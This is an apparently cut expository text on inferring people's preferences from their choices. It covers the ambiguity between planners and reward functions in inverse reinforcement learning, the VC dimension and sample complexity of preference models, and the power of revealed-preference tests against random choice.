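Grace accepts that an observer can find a utility function for any behaviour, but denies that this makes the agent coherent. She compares two couples, each sitting in a parked car. One couple is happy there. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both couples are doing the same thing, but for different reasons, and they will probably do different things later.

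She also imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing to evening-only access, so it ends up paying $6. A utility function over histories could rank this exact sequence highest. But if the assistant internally weighs money against gym access differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards, and it or its makers have a reason to correct it. An observer who could examine the assistant's decision process might therefore detect an inconsistency that its purchases do not prove.

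Grace also replies that a hypothesis can be informative without ruling anything out, as long as it makes some behaviour more likely than other behaviour. If the observer thinks most agents care about things like money, points or clicks, a circle of costly trades is surprising even though some utility function explains it. This gives the observer evidence, but the evidence depends on a prior opinion about what agents usually want. If the observer instead gave every history an independent random utility drawn from the same distribution, every history would be equally likely to be the best, and learning that the agent maximizes utility would not help predict its behaviour. Grace offers her view of what agents tend to want as a plausible guess, and acknowledges that people have remained stubbornly inconsistent in some choices between gambles.

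### Mistakes of an unknown kind

The observer can also keep the options fixed and assume that the person may choose badly, as people often do. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) mentions someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

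Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the explanation of behaviour into two parts. A reward function R gives each action in each state a number from −1 to 1. A planner p is a rule, perhaps a flawed one, that turns a reward function into a policy. A person's policy is p(R), and an observer who sees only the policy has to work out both p and R. They assume that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so observing more of the person's behaviour can't help.

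They then state a "no free lunch" theorem: for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy.

Suppose Bob chooses A over B, B over C and A over C, which looks like an ordinary ranking. Three explanations fit equally well:

| Bob's planner | Bob's reward function |
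|---|---|
| Always picks the better option | A is best, then B, then C |
| Always picks the worse option | C is best, then B, then A |
| Always picks the earlier letter | All three are equally good |

Armstrong and Mindermann build explanations like these for any policy. One reward function assigns 1 to the action the person takes in each state and 0 to every other action, which is Shah's construction again. A perfect maximizer of this reward behaves the same as a perfect minimizer of its negative. An indifferent planner, which has the policy built in, also behaves this way with a reward of 0 everywhere. Even a circular pattern of answers fits, because the observer can build that pattern into the planner.

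An assistant that acts on the wrong explanation can do a lot of harm. Its regret is the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward its own policy earns. If Bob's reward function could be anything, every policy has a regret of at least half the largest possible under some reward function. Suppose that under R the best policy earns 10, the worst earns 0, and the assistant's earns 7. Its regret is 3 if Bob's reward function is R, and 7 if it is −R. The two add up to 10 whatever the assistant's policy, so one of them must be at least 5. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved this bound in 2017 for an agent that observes a corrupted reward. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018) therefore saw little novelty in the no-free-lunch result, and thought the important contribution was the argument about simplicity that follows it.

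### What it helps to know about the planner

Reward functions remain ambiguous when the observer knows the planner, but much less so. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers a softmax planner, which chooses actions at random but favours better ones according to a fixed formula. If the observer also knows how actions affect the world and how the person discounts the future, then any two reward functions that fit the policy differ only by *shaping*. Shaping adds some number Φ(s) to the reward in each state s and subtracts the expected value of Φ in the next state, discounted by one step. Over time, these terms cancel, except for the number for the starting state, which no action can change.

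The observer does not always need to remove this ambiguity. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that some quantities are the same under every reward function that fits the behaviour, so the behaviour can identify them without identifying the reward function.

An observer who assumes less about a person's planner can infer less about their values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a person who is still learning how to get what they want. If the observer assumes only that the person's average regret eventually vanishes, behaviour reveals the preferred action in each state but nothing general about how the person ranks the others. Assuming a softmax planner lets the observer limit the error in the inferred reward, but the paper notes that nobody could follow such a planner perfectly without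 knowing each action's exact value.

Knowing the planner narrows down the reward function, but it may not provide a test. Rawat and Rust's logarithm trick finds a reward function that makes a softmax planner match any action probabilities, provided none is zero. For a test, the observer also has to restrict the rewards, for instance by letting them depend only on the person's state. Suppose two doors lead to the same room, and somebody uses the left one nine times out of ten. If only the room matters, a softmax planner would use both doors equally often, so no reward function fits this person. Their behaviour contradicts the combination of the planner and the restriction, but it doesn't show which of the two is wrong. The restriction would be wrong if, for example, the person likes the left door itself.

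### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

Scientists always have many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether this would also work for preferences. They measured the simplicity of a planner and reward function together by their *description length* (also known as Kolmogorov complexity), the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair.

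Given the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits a person's behaviour, a short piece of code can apply the planner to the reward function to get the policy. Another short piece can turn that policy into a degenerate pair, for instance a planner that ignores its input and always returns the policy, with a reward of 0 everywhere. The degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair.

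Similarly, any pair of planner and reward function has an opposite of nearly the same length. If we negate the reward function and change the planner so that it treats each reward function as it used to treat its negative, the two changes cancel and the behaviour stays the same. Simplicity therefore gives at most a slight reason to think that Bob wants what he appears to want rather than the opposite.

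Both results assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which these operations are short. Somebody could design a language that describes the true pair with a single symbol, but they would have to know the true pair first. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered a measure that counts a program's running time, and found that the indifferent planner still did well. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three standard degenerate pairs, but would probably allow others, such as a pair that uses one degenerate explanation in half of the states and another in the rest.

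These results show that the degenerate pairs are almost as simple as anything that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is more complicated, but the results do not show this, and they state it only as a conjecture. Their main reason is that the true pair would contain a lot of information about mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of the planner would have to include the strength of the effect for each product and each person. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. The NeurIPS reviewer objected that the draft had not justified assuming that this information is complex, but found the authors' later explanation convincing.

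The conjecture could still be false. Bob's behaviour comes from his brain, and the shortest program that reproduces it might represent his goals and pursue them imperfectly. The true pair would then be among the simplest, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they would have to contain that program too. Small differences in length matter if the observer halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, as is usual with this measure. A ten-bit difference would make the shorter explanation about 1,000 times more probable. But nobody knows which explanation is shorter, so simplicity has not yet helped much in choosing between them.

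A similar argument seems to apply to physics, where one could move all the complexity of the universe out of the laws and into the initial conditions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, explains why the problem is worse for preferences. It describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Choosing this theory over general relativity would be silly but would not change any prediction. Two reward functions can also predict exactly the same behaviour, and then no observation of that behaviour can change their relative probability. But an AI that maximized one of them might act very differently from an AI that maximized the other.

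A commenter on the post gives the example of someone who drinks a lot of coffee. They may want it, or they may wish to drink less but be unable to wake up without it. An AI that accepted the second explanation would help them cut down. But an AI with a different theory of mistakes might conclude that everyone who hasn't tried heroin is making a mistake, because people who try it then act as though they want it.

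### Assuming particular mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions* about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what somebody else wants and where that person is going wrong.

Knowing how a person reaches a decision can help, but we still need assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who calls with a very strong hand. She may want to win money, and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. The two goals are opposites, yet calling is rational in either case. Reading the procedure in her head could show whether she estimated her chances from the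 cards or from her opponent's manner, but we would still have to know which part of the procedure represented the cards.

Evans and colleagues took the more practical approach of assuming particular kinds of mistake. Their simulated agents can have false beliefs and can be inconsistent over time. Suppose a person divides the value of a reward by 1 + d, where d is the delay in days. They will take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 to them. But they will choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days, because 110/32 is more than 100/31. On day 30, they will change their mind and take the $100.

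In the experiments, an agent walks around a small map with a vegetarian cafe and two branches of a donut store. A *naive* agent heads for the cafe but gives in to temptation when it passes a donut store. A *sophisticated* agent foresees this and takes a longer route that avoids the store. The observer considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, types of agent and levels of random error, and calculates how probable each is given the route.

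One agent went to the donut store twice and to the cafe once, but on the way to the cafe it took a detour that avoided a donut store. The model with temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that this agent preferred the cafe. A model without temptation inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the detour only as random error. Evans and colleagues showed the three trips to 50 people, and 54% thought the agent preferred the cafe.

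This model avoids the worst ambiguities by including only agents that range from choosing at random to maximizing perfectly, so none of them tries to get what it likes least. The model also makes specific predictions about temptation, which an observer who allows any planner cannot do. If a person kept eating donuts out of temptation but really preferred the cafe, they should choose the cafe when ordering lunch a day ahead. If they ordered donuts then too, that would count against temptation as the explanation.

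The evidence that the assumptions are correct is weaker. The 54% has a margin of error of 7 points, so it is compatible with an even split. The model's 0.59 rises if the observer initially thinks large random errors are less likely. And the agent was only a figure on a map, so it had no actual preference for the model or the human judges to get right. Their agreement suggests that the model captures some of the assumptions people make about each other, which is useful, but those assumptions could be wrong. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a standard other than human judgement.

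### Menus nobody offered

Economists have many theories of people who choose imperfectly in a specific way, for instance by overlooking some options. These theories rule out some behaviour, but an observer who checks only the choices a person has made can miss a contradiction. Ten options form 1,013 menus of two or more, so the observer usually won't have seen most of the person's possible choices.

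de Clippel and Rozen (2021), in *Bounded rationality and limited data sets*, argue that reproducing the observed choices is not enough. The theory must also allow some complete set of choices, one from every possible menu, that agrees with those already seen. An ordinary ranking always passes this further check if it fits the data, because the person can go on choosing the highest-ranked option from any new menu. Other theories may not.

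The simplest example is Bob's circle. Suppose we assume that Bob chooses something from every menu and never chooses an option that something else on the menu beats, but we don't require "beats" to be transitive. His three choices between pairs then fit the theory if A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. But on the menu of all three options, each is beaten by another, so whatever he chose would violate the theory. His three choices have therefore already refuted it.

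The problem is harder to spot in the theory of *limited attention*, which Yusufcan Masatlioglu and colleagues proposed in 2012. In this theory, a person has an ordinary strict ranking but notices only some of the options on each menu, and chooses the best of those. Removing an option they had not noticed does not change what they notice. The table gives an example from de Clippel and Rozen, with the options relabelled. The last column shows what a person with the ranking A, C, D, B, E could have noticed.

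| Menu | Choice | Options noticed |
|---|---|---|
| A, D | D | D |
| D, E | E | E |
| A, B, C | C | B, C |
| A, C, D | A | A, C, D |
| B, C, D | B | B |
| B, D, E | D | B, D, E |

An observer who looked only at these six menus would wrongly conclude that the theory fits, because each choice is the best of the options noticed and no two rows break the rule about removing options. No complete set of choices under the theory matches these six, which we can show by working out what the person would choose from B and C.

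The person chose A from the menu A, C, D, but chose D when C was missing. They must therefore have noticed C on the larger menu, and since they chose A anyway, they prefer A to C. They also chose D from B, D, E, but chose E when B was missing, so they must have noticed B and prefer D to B.

The person chose C from the menu A, B, C. Since they prefer A to C, they cannot have noticed A, and removing it would not change their choice. They would therefore choose C from the menu B, C. But they also chose B from the menu B, C, D, although they prefer D to B, so they cannot have noticed D. Removing D would not change their choice either, so they would choose B from the menu B, C, which contradicts the earlier conclusion that they would choose C.

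The stricter check assumes that the theory applies to menus the person has never seen, and that they would choose something from each. Someone could defend the first theory by saying that Bob would choose nothing from a menu of all three options. But that is a different theory, and an observer could test it by offering him that menu.

Checking every possible extension can be laborious. De Clippel and Rozen show that some theories of imperfect choice are about as easy to test as an ordinary ranking, but that testing limited attention is NP-hard, so computer scientists do not expect to find a method that is fast for all data sets. The observer can avoid this problem by choosing the menus well. Suppose the person chooses different options from two menus, and both options are on both menus. If the data always include the person's choice from the shared options alone, the test becomes easy again.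 In the example, the menus A, B, C and B, C, D share B and C, the one pair the observer needed to ask about.

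## How many choices a preference model can always absorb

An observer who chooses the menus can choose them badly, by accident or on purpose. Basu and Echenique imagine a strategic proponent, who is a theorist wanting to publish evidence for a theory of choice, and a sceptic, who is a journal editor. The theorist cannot tamper with the subject's answers but writes the questionnaire, a list of pairs of options.

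The editor worries that the theory *shatters* the questions. A list of k two-way questions has 2^k possible patterns of answers, and a preference model shatters the list if, for each pattern, it contains a preference that rationalizes it. Indifference between all the options would otherwise rationalize every pattern, so Basu and Echenique assume that the subject picks the first option in a pair unless the second is strictly better.

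The *VC dimension* of a model, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of questions the model shatters. If the dimension is 9, the theorist can find nine questions for which no pattern of answers would refute the theory, but any ten questions have at least one pattern that would. The editor can therefore make sure the theory is refutable by requiring ten questions, whatever they are. If the dimension is infinite, no number of questions guarantees this, and the editor has to look at the questions themselves.

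### Rankings and favourite points

If people rank options strictly, their answers can conflict only when the questions form a closed loop, and N options allow at most N − 1 questions without one. The VC dimension of strict rankings is therefore N − 1, which is 2 for three options and 9 for ten. If the number of options is unlimited, the dimension is infinite, because the theorist can ask about any number of pairs that have no option in common. The theory that people have complete and transitive preferences, with nothing added, can therefore absorb any number of answers to such questions.

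A model has a smaller VC dimension if choices between some options limit the choices it allows between others. Suppose Bob has a favourite room temperature and always picks whichever of two temperatures is closer to it. If he chooses 26 degrees over 16, his favourite is above 21. If he chooses 18 over 20, it is below 19. Those two answers together refute the model. Any two questions have some pair of answers that would refute it, so its VC dimension is 1.

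A slightly weaker assumption changes this. *Single-peaked* preferences also have a favourite point, and options get worse farther from it in either direction, but possibly faster on one side. Basu and Echenique say that this model cannot shatter two questions, which is true only if neither pair lies inside the other. The pair 18 and 20 lies inside the pair 16 and 26. Someone whose favourite is 18 but who hates the cold might choose 18 over 20 and 26 over 16, and single-peaked preferences can also explain the other three patterns. With more nested pairs, the model can shatter any number of questions.

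### Bets on uncertain events

Basu and Echenique focus mainly on choices whose payoffs depend on which of several *states of the world* is true. In the version of expected utility theory they study, the person assigns their own probability to each state. The person is also risk-neutral, meaning they value money in proportion to the amount, so the probabilities are the only unknowns.

Suppose tomorrow will be rainy, snowy or dry. Bob can have $30 for certain or a bet that pays $90 if it rains. He takes the bet if he thinks the probability of rain is at least a third. Then he gets the same offer for snow. All four patterns of answers fit some set of probabilities, so the model shatters these two questions. If he then gets the same offer for dry weather, he might end up refusing all three bets. Each kind of weather would need a probability below a third, but the three probabilities must add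 up to 1, so this pattern would refute the model.

In general, the VC dimension is one less than the number of states. Basu and Echenique's figure is one higher because their proof omits the case where the person refuses every bet. Either way, the dimension grows linearly with the number of states. By their figure, 11 observations are enough to satisfy the editor when there are 10 states.

Somebody who knows nothing about the local weather might well refuse all three bets, because many people dislike betting on unknown probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg described choices of this kind in 1961, and economists have since developed more flexible models to explain them. *Choquet expected utility* replaces probabilities with weights that need not be additive, so "rain or snow" can have more weight than the sum of the weights for rain and snow. In *max–min expected utility*, the person has a set of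 probability distributions and values each option at its lowest average payoff under any of them.

This flexibility makes the models much harder to refute. With 10 states, there are 252 events of exactly five states. For each one, the theorist asks whether Bob would accept an even bet of $50 that the true state is among the five. Under the Choquet model, he accepts if the event's weight is at least one half. The only restriction on the weights is that an event cannot weigh less than another event inside it, and none of the 252 events is inside another. The model can therefore explain any pattern of acceptances and refusals. If the weights had to be ordinary probabilities, two of these bets could be enough to refute the model, because Bob could not consistently refuse both a bet on an event and a bet against it.

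| Number of states | VC dimension of expected utility | Choquet expected utility | Max–min expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | at least 3 | infinite |
| 10 | 9 | at least 252 | infinite |
| 20 | 19 | at least 184,756 | infinite |

The Choquet model has a finite dimension, at most 1,025 for 10 states, so in principle a questionnaire can be long enough that the model cannot fit every possible set of answers. No length guarantees this for the max–min model with three or more states. A max–min person who would accept two gambles would also accept any mixture of them, so the gambles they accept form a convex region. The model allows almost any such region. Basu and Echenique place the theorist's gambles along an arc. For any selection of points on an arc, some polygon has those points as its corners and leaves the others outside. Likewise, for any selection of these gambles, some max–min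 person accepts those and refuses the rest.

Adding restrictions makes the max–min model refutable again. With only two states, the set of distributions reduces to a lowest and a highest probability, and the VC dimension is 2. With more states, limiting how many extreme distributions the set can have is enough.

### A reward that is linear in features

AI researchers often assume that a reward is a weighted sum of features. Let φ(x) be a list of d numbers that describe option x, and let the reward be w·φ(x), where w is a list of d unknown weights. In comparison i, the person chooses between x_i and y_i, whose features differ by z_i = φ(x_i) − φ(y_i). Choosing x_i means w·z_i is positive, and choosing y_i means it is negative.

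Suppose the differences z_i in d comparisons are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. Let s_i be 1 if the person chose x_i and −1 if they chose y_i. The equations w·z_i = s_i are then d independent equations in d unknowns, so they have a solution w whatever the person chose. That w fits every choice, so the model shatters the d comparisons.

The model cannot shatter d + 1 differences. Any d + 1 differences are linearly dependent, so there are numbers c_i, not all zero, for which the sum of c_i z_i is zero. The sum of c_i (w·z_i) is therefore zero for every choice of weights w. If the answers required w·z_i to have the same sign as c_i wherever c_i is not zero, this sum would have to be positive, which is impossible. No weights fit that pattern of answers or its exact reverse, so the VC dimension is d.

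For example, suppose a traveller's reward depends only on money and time. On one trip, the traveller can take a flight that is $100 cheaper but one hour longer than the alternative. On another trip, the cheaper flight also saves $100 but takes three hours longer.

| Accepts one extra hour | Accepts three extra hours | Weights that fit (per $100 saved, per hour saved) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1, 0 |
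| Yes | No | 2, 1 |
| No | No | 0, 1 |
| No | Yes | −2, −1 |

The last traveller refuses one extra hour but accepts three for the same saving. The linear model can fit this pattern only if the traveller likes spending more money and more time. An observer who requires both weights to be positive can count the pattern as a refutation of the model. Without that requirement, the observer needs a third question to test it, such as whether the traveller would accept two extra hours to save $100. Under the model, anyone who accepts both one hour and three also accepts two, and anyone who refuses both also refuses two, so the model rules out two of the eight possible patterns of answers.

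Requiring positive weights helps less when there are many features, because it lowers the VC dimension only from d to d − 1. Risk-neutral expected utility is an example of a model with positive weights, where the features are states and the weights are their probabilities.

Ellis and Huang gave their language model thirteen choices for each subject. That many choices could not test a linear reward with 13 or more features if the feature differences between the options were linearly independent. With 13 features, a fourteenth choice would make refutation possible, but it might rule out only two of the 16,384 possible patterns of answers. A questionnaire about rankings has to avoid closed loops of comparisons, but when features vary continuously, comparisons picked at random almost always have independent differences, provided there are no more comparisons than features.

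A neural-network reward model typically computes its score as a weighted sum of several thousand internal features. With 4,096 features, a developer could match any answers to 4,096 comparisons by training only the weights in that sum, provided the feature differences between the paired options are linearly independent. Training the rest of the network adds more freedom. To test such a model on a few of one person's choices, the developer would have to fix most of it beforehand, for instance by learning most of the weights from other people's choices and fitting only two or three to this person's.

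### Why counting parameters is not enough

The VC dimension equals the number of weights in the linear model, but not in every model. *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (Chase and Prasad, 2018) studies choices between plans that pay different amounts over T periods. If each period can have any weight, the dimension is between T − 1 and T + 1. The usual models of impatience derive all the weights from one or two parameters, and their dimension grows only with the logarithm of T.

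Exponential discounting, which multiplies a payoff by δ for each period of delay, shows why. The choice between two plans over T periods depends on the sign of a polynomial in δ, which changes at most T − 1 times. The answers to k questions can therefore change at no more than k(T − 1) values of δ. Those values and the intervals between them give at most 2k(T − 1) + 1 patterns of answers, while shattering k questions requires 2^k. This limits k to 6 for 10 periods and to 11 for 100.

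However, a model with a single parameter can also absorb any number of choices. *On the limitations of data-based price discrimination* (2022) mentions sine waves as a family with infinite VC dimension. Suppose, unrealistically, that a person's utility for a quantity x is sin(ax), where only a is unknown, and the theorist asks whether they would rather have x or nothing. For suitable quantities, some value of a makes utility positive at every quantity the person accepted and negative at every quantity they refused, however many there are.

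### Predicting the next choice

Machine-learning researchers use the VC dimension to work out how much data a system needs to make good predictions. *Recovering utility* (2023) explains that it also applies to preferences, because a preference sorts each pair of options into "first is better" or "second is better", and recovering it from choices means learning a classifier.

Suppose the questions come at random from a fixed source, and Bob answers them according to some preference in the model. The observer picks any preference in the model that agrees with his answers and uses it to predict his answers to new questions from the same source. The observer wants to be wrong on at most a fraction ε of these, and accepts a probability δ of doing worse. Anselm Blumer and colleagues proved in 1989 that a single finite sample size guarantees this for every source and every preference in the model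 exactly when the VC dimension is finite. Chase and Prasad put the best possible sample size on the order of (D + log(1/δ))/ε, where D is the VC dimension. For 13 features, an error rate of 10% and 95% confidence, this is about 160 choices, up to a constant factor.

The guarantee works because a bad fit is unlikely to match the answers to many questions. A member of the model that is wrong more than one time in ten has less than a 1 in 37,000 chance of matching the answers to 100 random questions. If the model can produce enough different patterns of answers, some bad member may still match by luck. But once the number of questions exceeds the VC dimension, the model cannot produce every pattern. A linear reward with 13 features can produce at most about 2 × 10^15 of the roughly 10^30 possible patterns of answers to 100 comparisons. As more questions are added, each bad member's chance of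 matching every answer shrinks faster than the number of patterns grows.

If the VC dimension is infinite, this argument fails for the same reason that the theory is hard to refute. Suppose Bob has chosen one film from each of a hundred pairs, with no film in more than one pair. His next choice, between two new films, cannot contradict the theory that he has a ranking, and the first hundred choices do not help to predict it. A restriction that connects the choices would solve both problems, because the model could then use the earlier choices to predict the next one, and that prediction could be wrong.

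*Falsifiable ⇒ Learnable* (Balduzzi, 2014) makes this connection more direct by proving a limit on prediction error that depends on how falsifiable a theory is. To measure falsifiability, Balduzzi finds the share of answers that the theory's best-fitting member gets wrong for each possible pattern of answers, averages these shares, and doubles the result. A theory that shatters the questions scores 0, and a theory with only one member scores 1. The best prediction strategy's error exceeds that of the theory's best explanation after the fact by at most 1 minus this score. With three options and three questions, six of the eight patterns fit a ranking perfectly and the other two fit with one answer wrong, so the score is only 1/6. The resulting limit on the extra error, 5/6, is useless, since guessing at random would be wrong half the time.

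The version of these guarantees that Basu and Echenique use requires Bob's preference to belong to the model. Balduzzi's version holds even if the theory is false, but it guarantees only that predictions will be about as good as the theory's explanations. Both versions cover only new questions from the same source as the old ones. Thousands of observations of Bob choosing cheap domestic flights would give no guarantee about his choice of a long-haul flight.

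An observer can sometimes find the preference eventually even when the VC dimension is infinite. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers and colleagues give conditions under which every sequence of fitted preferences approaches the true one as the experiment grows. The main condition is that whenever one option is at least as good as another, some option close to the first is strictly better than some option close to the second. But the number of questions needed may depend on the true preference, so the observer cannot know in advance when to stop.

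### Sample sizes for shoppers

Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra applied this kind of analysis to purchases in 2006. According to *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (Zadimoghaddam and Roth, 2018), Beigman and Vohra found that if the observer assumes only that more is better, no finite number of purchases guarantees useful predictions from every source of prices and budgets. By Afriat's theorem, also assuming concave utility does not help. Prediction becomes possible if small changes in prices and income cannot cause large changes in purchases, but the known bounds on the sample size rise steeply with the number of goods. Under Gauthier and colleagues' bound, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of purchases by roughly 32 for two goods and roughly 8,000 for ten.

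Linear utility needs far fewer choices. Zadimoghaddam and Roth use the fact that a shopper with linear utility first buys whatever gives the most value per dollar. If Bob buys all the coffee on offer at $4 before he buys any tea at $2, coffee must be worth at least twice as much to him as tea. Their method collects such limits for every pair of goods and needs about n²/ε purchases for n goods, ignoring a logarithmic factor. They proved only that the number must grow at least in proportion to n, and asked where between these two bounds the true number lies.

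In *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014) responded to an earlier version of the paper by proving that the right order is n/ε, again apart from logarithmic factors. For ten goods and a 10% error rate, this means about 100 purchases instead of 1,000. They also considered shoppers who want goods in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. In this case, the number of purchases needed doesn't grow with the number of goods, because what the shopper buys reveals the proportions. A single later purchase in different proportions would also be enough to refute the model.

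### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Chase and Prasad found that an observer who can ask any question at any time needs far fewer answers to learn than one who has to take questions at random. Suppose the observer assumes that Bob values an hour of his time between $0 and $100, and asks whether he would pay $50 to save an hour. The next question is about $75 if he says yes and $25 if he says no. Each answer halves the remaining range, so after seven answers the observer knows the value to within a dollar.

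But this procedure doesn't test the model, because each question falls inside the range that the earlier answers left open. The model can fit either answer, and all 128 possible sequences of answers end with a value that fits. The model's VC dimension is only 1, so if the observer had fixed any two different prices in advance, Bob could have refuted the model by agreeing to pay the higher one but not the lower one. The editor's rule about the length of a questionnaire therefore works only if the theorist writes the questions beforehand.

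An efficient search skips questions whose answers the model already predicts, but those are the questions that could refute it. To test the model as well as fit it, the observer has to ask some of them. After Bob agrees to pay $50, for example, the observer could ask whether he would pay $20.

### The smallest refutation

The VC dimension describes the questionnaire that is easiest for the model to fit, and an ordinary one may be much harder. The dimension is infinite for complete and transitive preferences over unlimited options, yet a person who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A contradicts the model in three answers. An editor who reads the questions can therefore accept a short experiment even when the VC dimension is infinite. The VC dimension doesn't measure how likely a typical questionnaire is to catch an inconsistent person.

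Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2010), in *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*, use logic rather than counting patterns. They define a theory's empirical content as the theory weakened just enough that it makes only falsifiable claims.

Utility maximization, for example, requires both that a person has a complete and transitive preference and that a utility function represents it. Suppose someone ranks bundles by the amount of the first good and looks at the second only to break ties. When quantities vary continuously, no utility function represents this preference, but some utility function will always fit a finite number of the person's choices. The requirement that a utility function exist therefore adds nothing that a finite number of choices could test.

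They prove that the content of any theory is a list of prohibitions, each ruling out some combination of observations. Transitivity, for instance, prohibits observing that x is at least as good as y, y is at least as good as z, and x is not at least as good as z. Whether a violation can be detected depends on what the observer can see. An observer who can see that one option is at least as good as another, but never that it is not, could not detect a violation, because the person choosing might be indifferent between all the options.

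Some theories also take more observations to refute than others. Samuelson's original condition compares purchases directly, so any violation can be shown with at most two observations. Houthakker's extension to chains of purchases has no such limit, because a long cycle may contain no shorter one. Checking only pairs of purchases could therefore miss the conflict.

Two assumptions can also have more empirical content together than separately. Suppose an observer can tell when somebody is hungry but can never establish that somebody is not. The claim that everyone is hungry then has no empirical content, because no observation can refute it. The claim that hungry people never skip lunch can be refuted, but only by someone who is visibly hungry and skips lunch. Anyone who skips lunch refutes the two claims together.

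## Whether the test would have caught a person choosing at random

A model can rule out some patterns of answers and still be very hard to refute. Ten questions that form a single loop around ten options have 1,024 possible patterns of answers, and only the two circular ones fail the test. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would pass 99.8% of the time, so an observer would learn almost nothing from a pass.

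The *power* of a test is the probability that it rejects the model when a stated alternative is true. Economists usually take random choice as the alternative, partly because it lets them calculate the power before anyone answers a question. The loop of ten questions has a power of 0.2% against random choice.

### Bronars's method

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker described an irrational consumer who is equally likely to buy any bundle on the budget line. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, used this consumer to measure the power of revealed preference tests. The method has four steps:

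1. Keep the prices and incomes that the real shoppers faced.
2. Replace each purchase with a bundle picked uniformly at random from the same budget line.
3. Check whether the simulated purchases violate GARP.
4. Repeat this many times. The share of simulated shoppers who violate GARP is the power.

We can calculate the test's power without a simulation for Bob's two budgets of 10, at prices (1, 2) and (2, 1). He violates GARP only if he buys fewer than 3⅓ units of the cheaper good both times. He can afford up to 10 units, so a random purchase is below 3⅓ units with probability 1/3. Random choices therefore violate GARP with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, which gives the test a power of about 11%.

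A person with a stable preference always passes, and a shopper choosing at random passes eight times in nine. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that Bob has a stable preference, rather than choosing at random, by 9/8. If the observer thought the two explanations equally likely beforehand, the probability of a stable preference rises from 50% to 53%.

More purchases greatly increase the test's power. Suppose Bob faces each budget five times. He violates GARP if at least one of his five purchases on each line lands in the conflicting third. The chance that all five purchases on a line miss that third is (2/3)^5, or about 13%, so the power is 0.87 × 0.87, or about 75%. A pass would then raise the observer's probability from 50% to 80%.

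Failure rates from different experiments are hard to compare unless we know how often random choices would fail each test. Andreoni and colleagues mention an experiment with ten budgets and eight goods in which 57% of subjects violated GARP, and another with five budgets and six kinds of orange juice in which 30% did. The subjects in the orange juice experiment may have been more consistent, or may just have had fewer chances to contradict themselves.

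### Tossing a coin for every answer

The same method works for choices between pairs of options. Suppose the observer asks about every pair of n options and rules out ties. That makes n(n−1)/2 questions and 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible patterns of answers. Each of the n! strict rankings produces a different pattern, so someone who tosses a coin for each answer passes with probability n!/2^(n(n−1)/2).

| Options | Questions | Patterns that fit a ranking | Possible patterns | Pass rate of coin flips |
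|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 64 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 120 | 1,024 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 15 | 720 | 32,768 | 2.2% |

Alice's three questions to Bob were a weak test, since three in four people choosing at random would pass. Six options are enough for a strong test, but it takes 15 answers, one for each pair of options.

The arrangement of the questions can matter more than their number. The table below shows four ways to ask ten questions.

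| Ten questions | Power against coin flips |
|---|---|
| Ten pairs with no option in common | 0% |
| One loop around ten options | 0.2% |
| Every pair of five options | 88.3% |
| The same pair ten times | 99.8% |

The last design is the best at catching a person who chooses at random, because such a person would almost certainly give different answers to the same question. It cannot detect a person who always chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. The loop of ten options almost never catches a random chooser, but it would always catch a person whose preferences run in a circle around those ten. A test's power therefore depends on the kind of behavior it is meant to detect, and an observer who reports the power should also state that behavior.

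### Random answers and a linear reward

A linear reward with d features has a VC dimension of d, so the first d comparisons may have no power. The power then rises gradually with each further comparison, at a rate shown by a count that the information theorist Thomas Cover published in 1965. The count assumes that the comparisons are in *general position*, meaning that any d of the feature differences are linearly independent.

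Let N(k, d) be the number of patterns of answers to k comparisons that some choice of weights can produce. Now add one more comparison. Every old pattern can continue with at least one of the two new answers. It can continue with both if some weights that fit the old answers leave the person exactly indifferent in the new comparison, because a tiny change to those weights can then tip the answer either way. Indifference imposes one equation on the weights, so d − 1 of them remain free, and they can produce N(k, d − 1) patterns of old answers. This gives the rule

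N(k + 1, d) = N(k, d) + N(k, d − 1).

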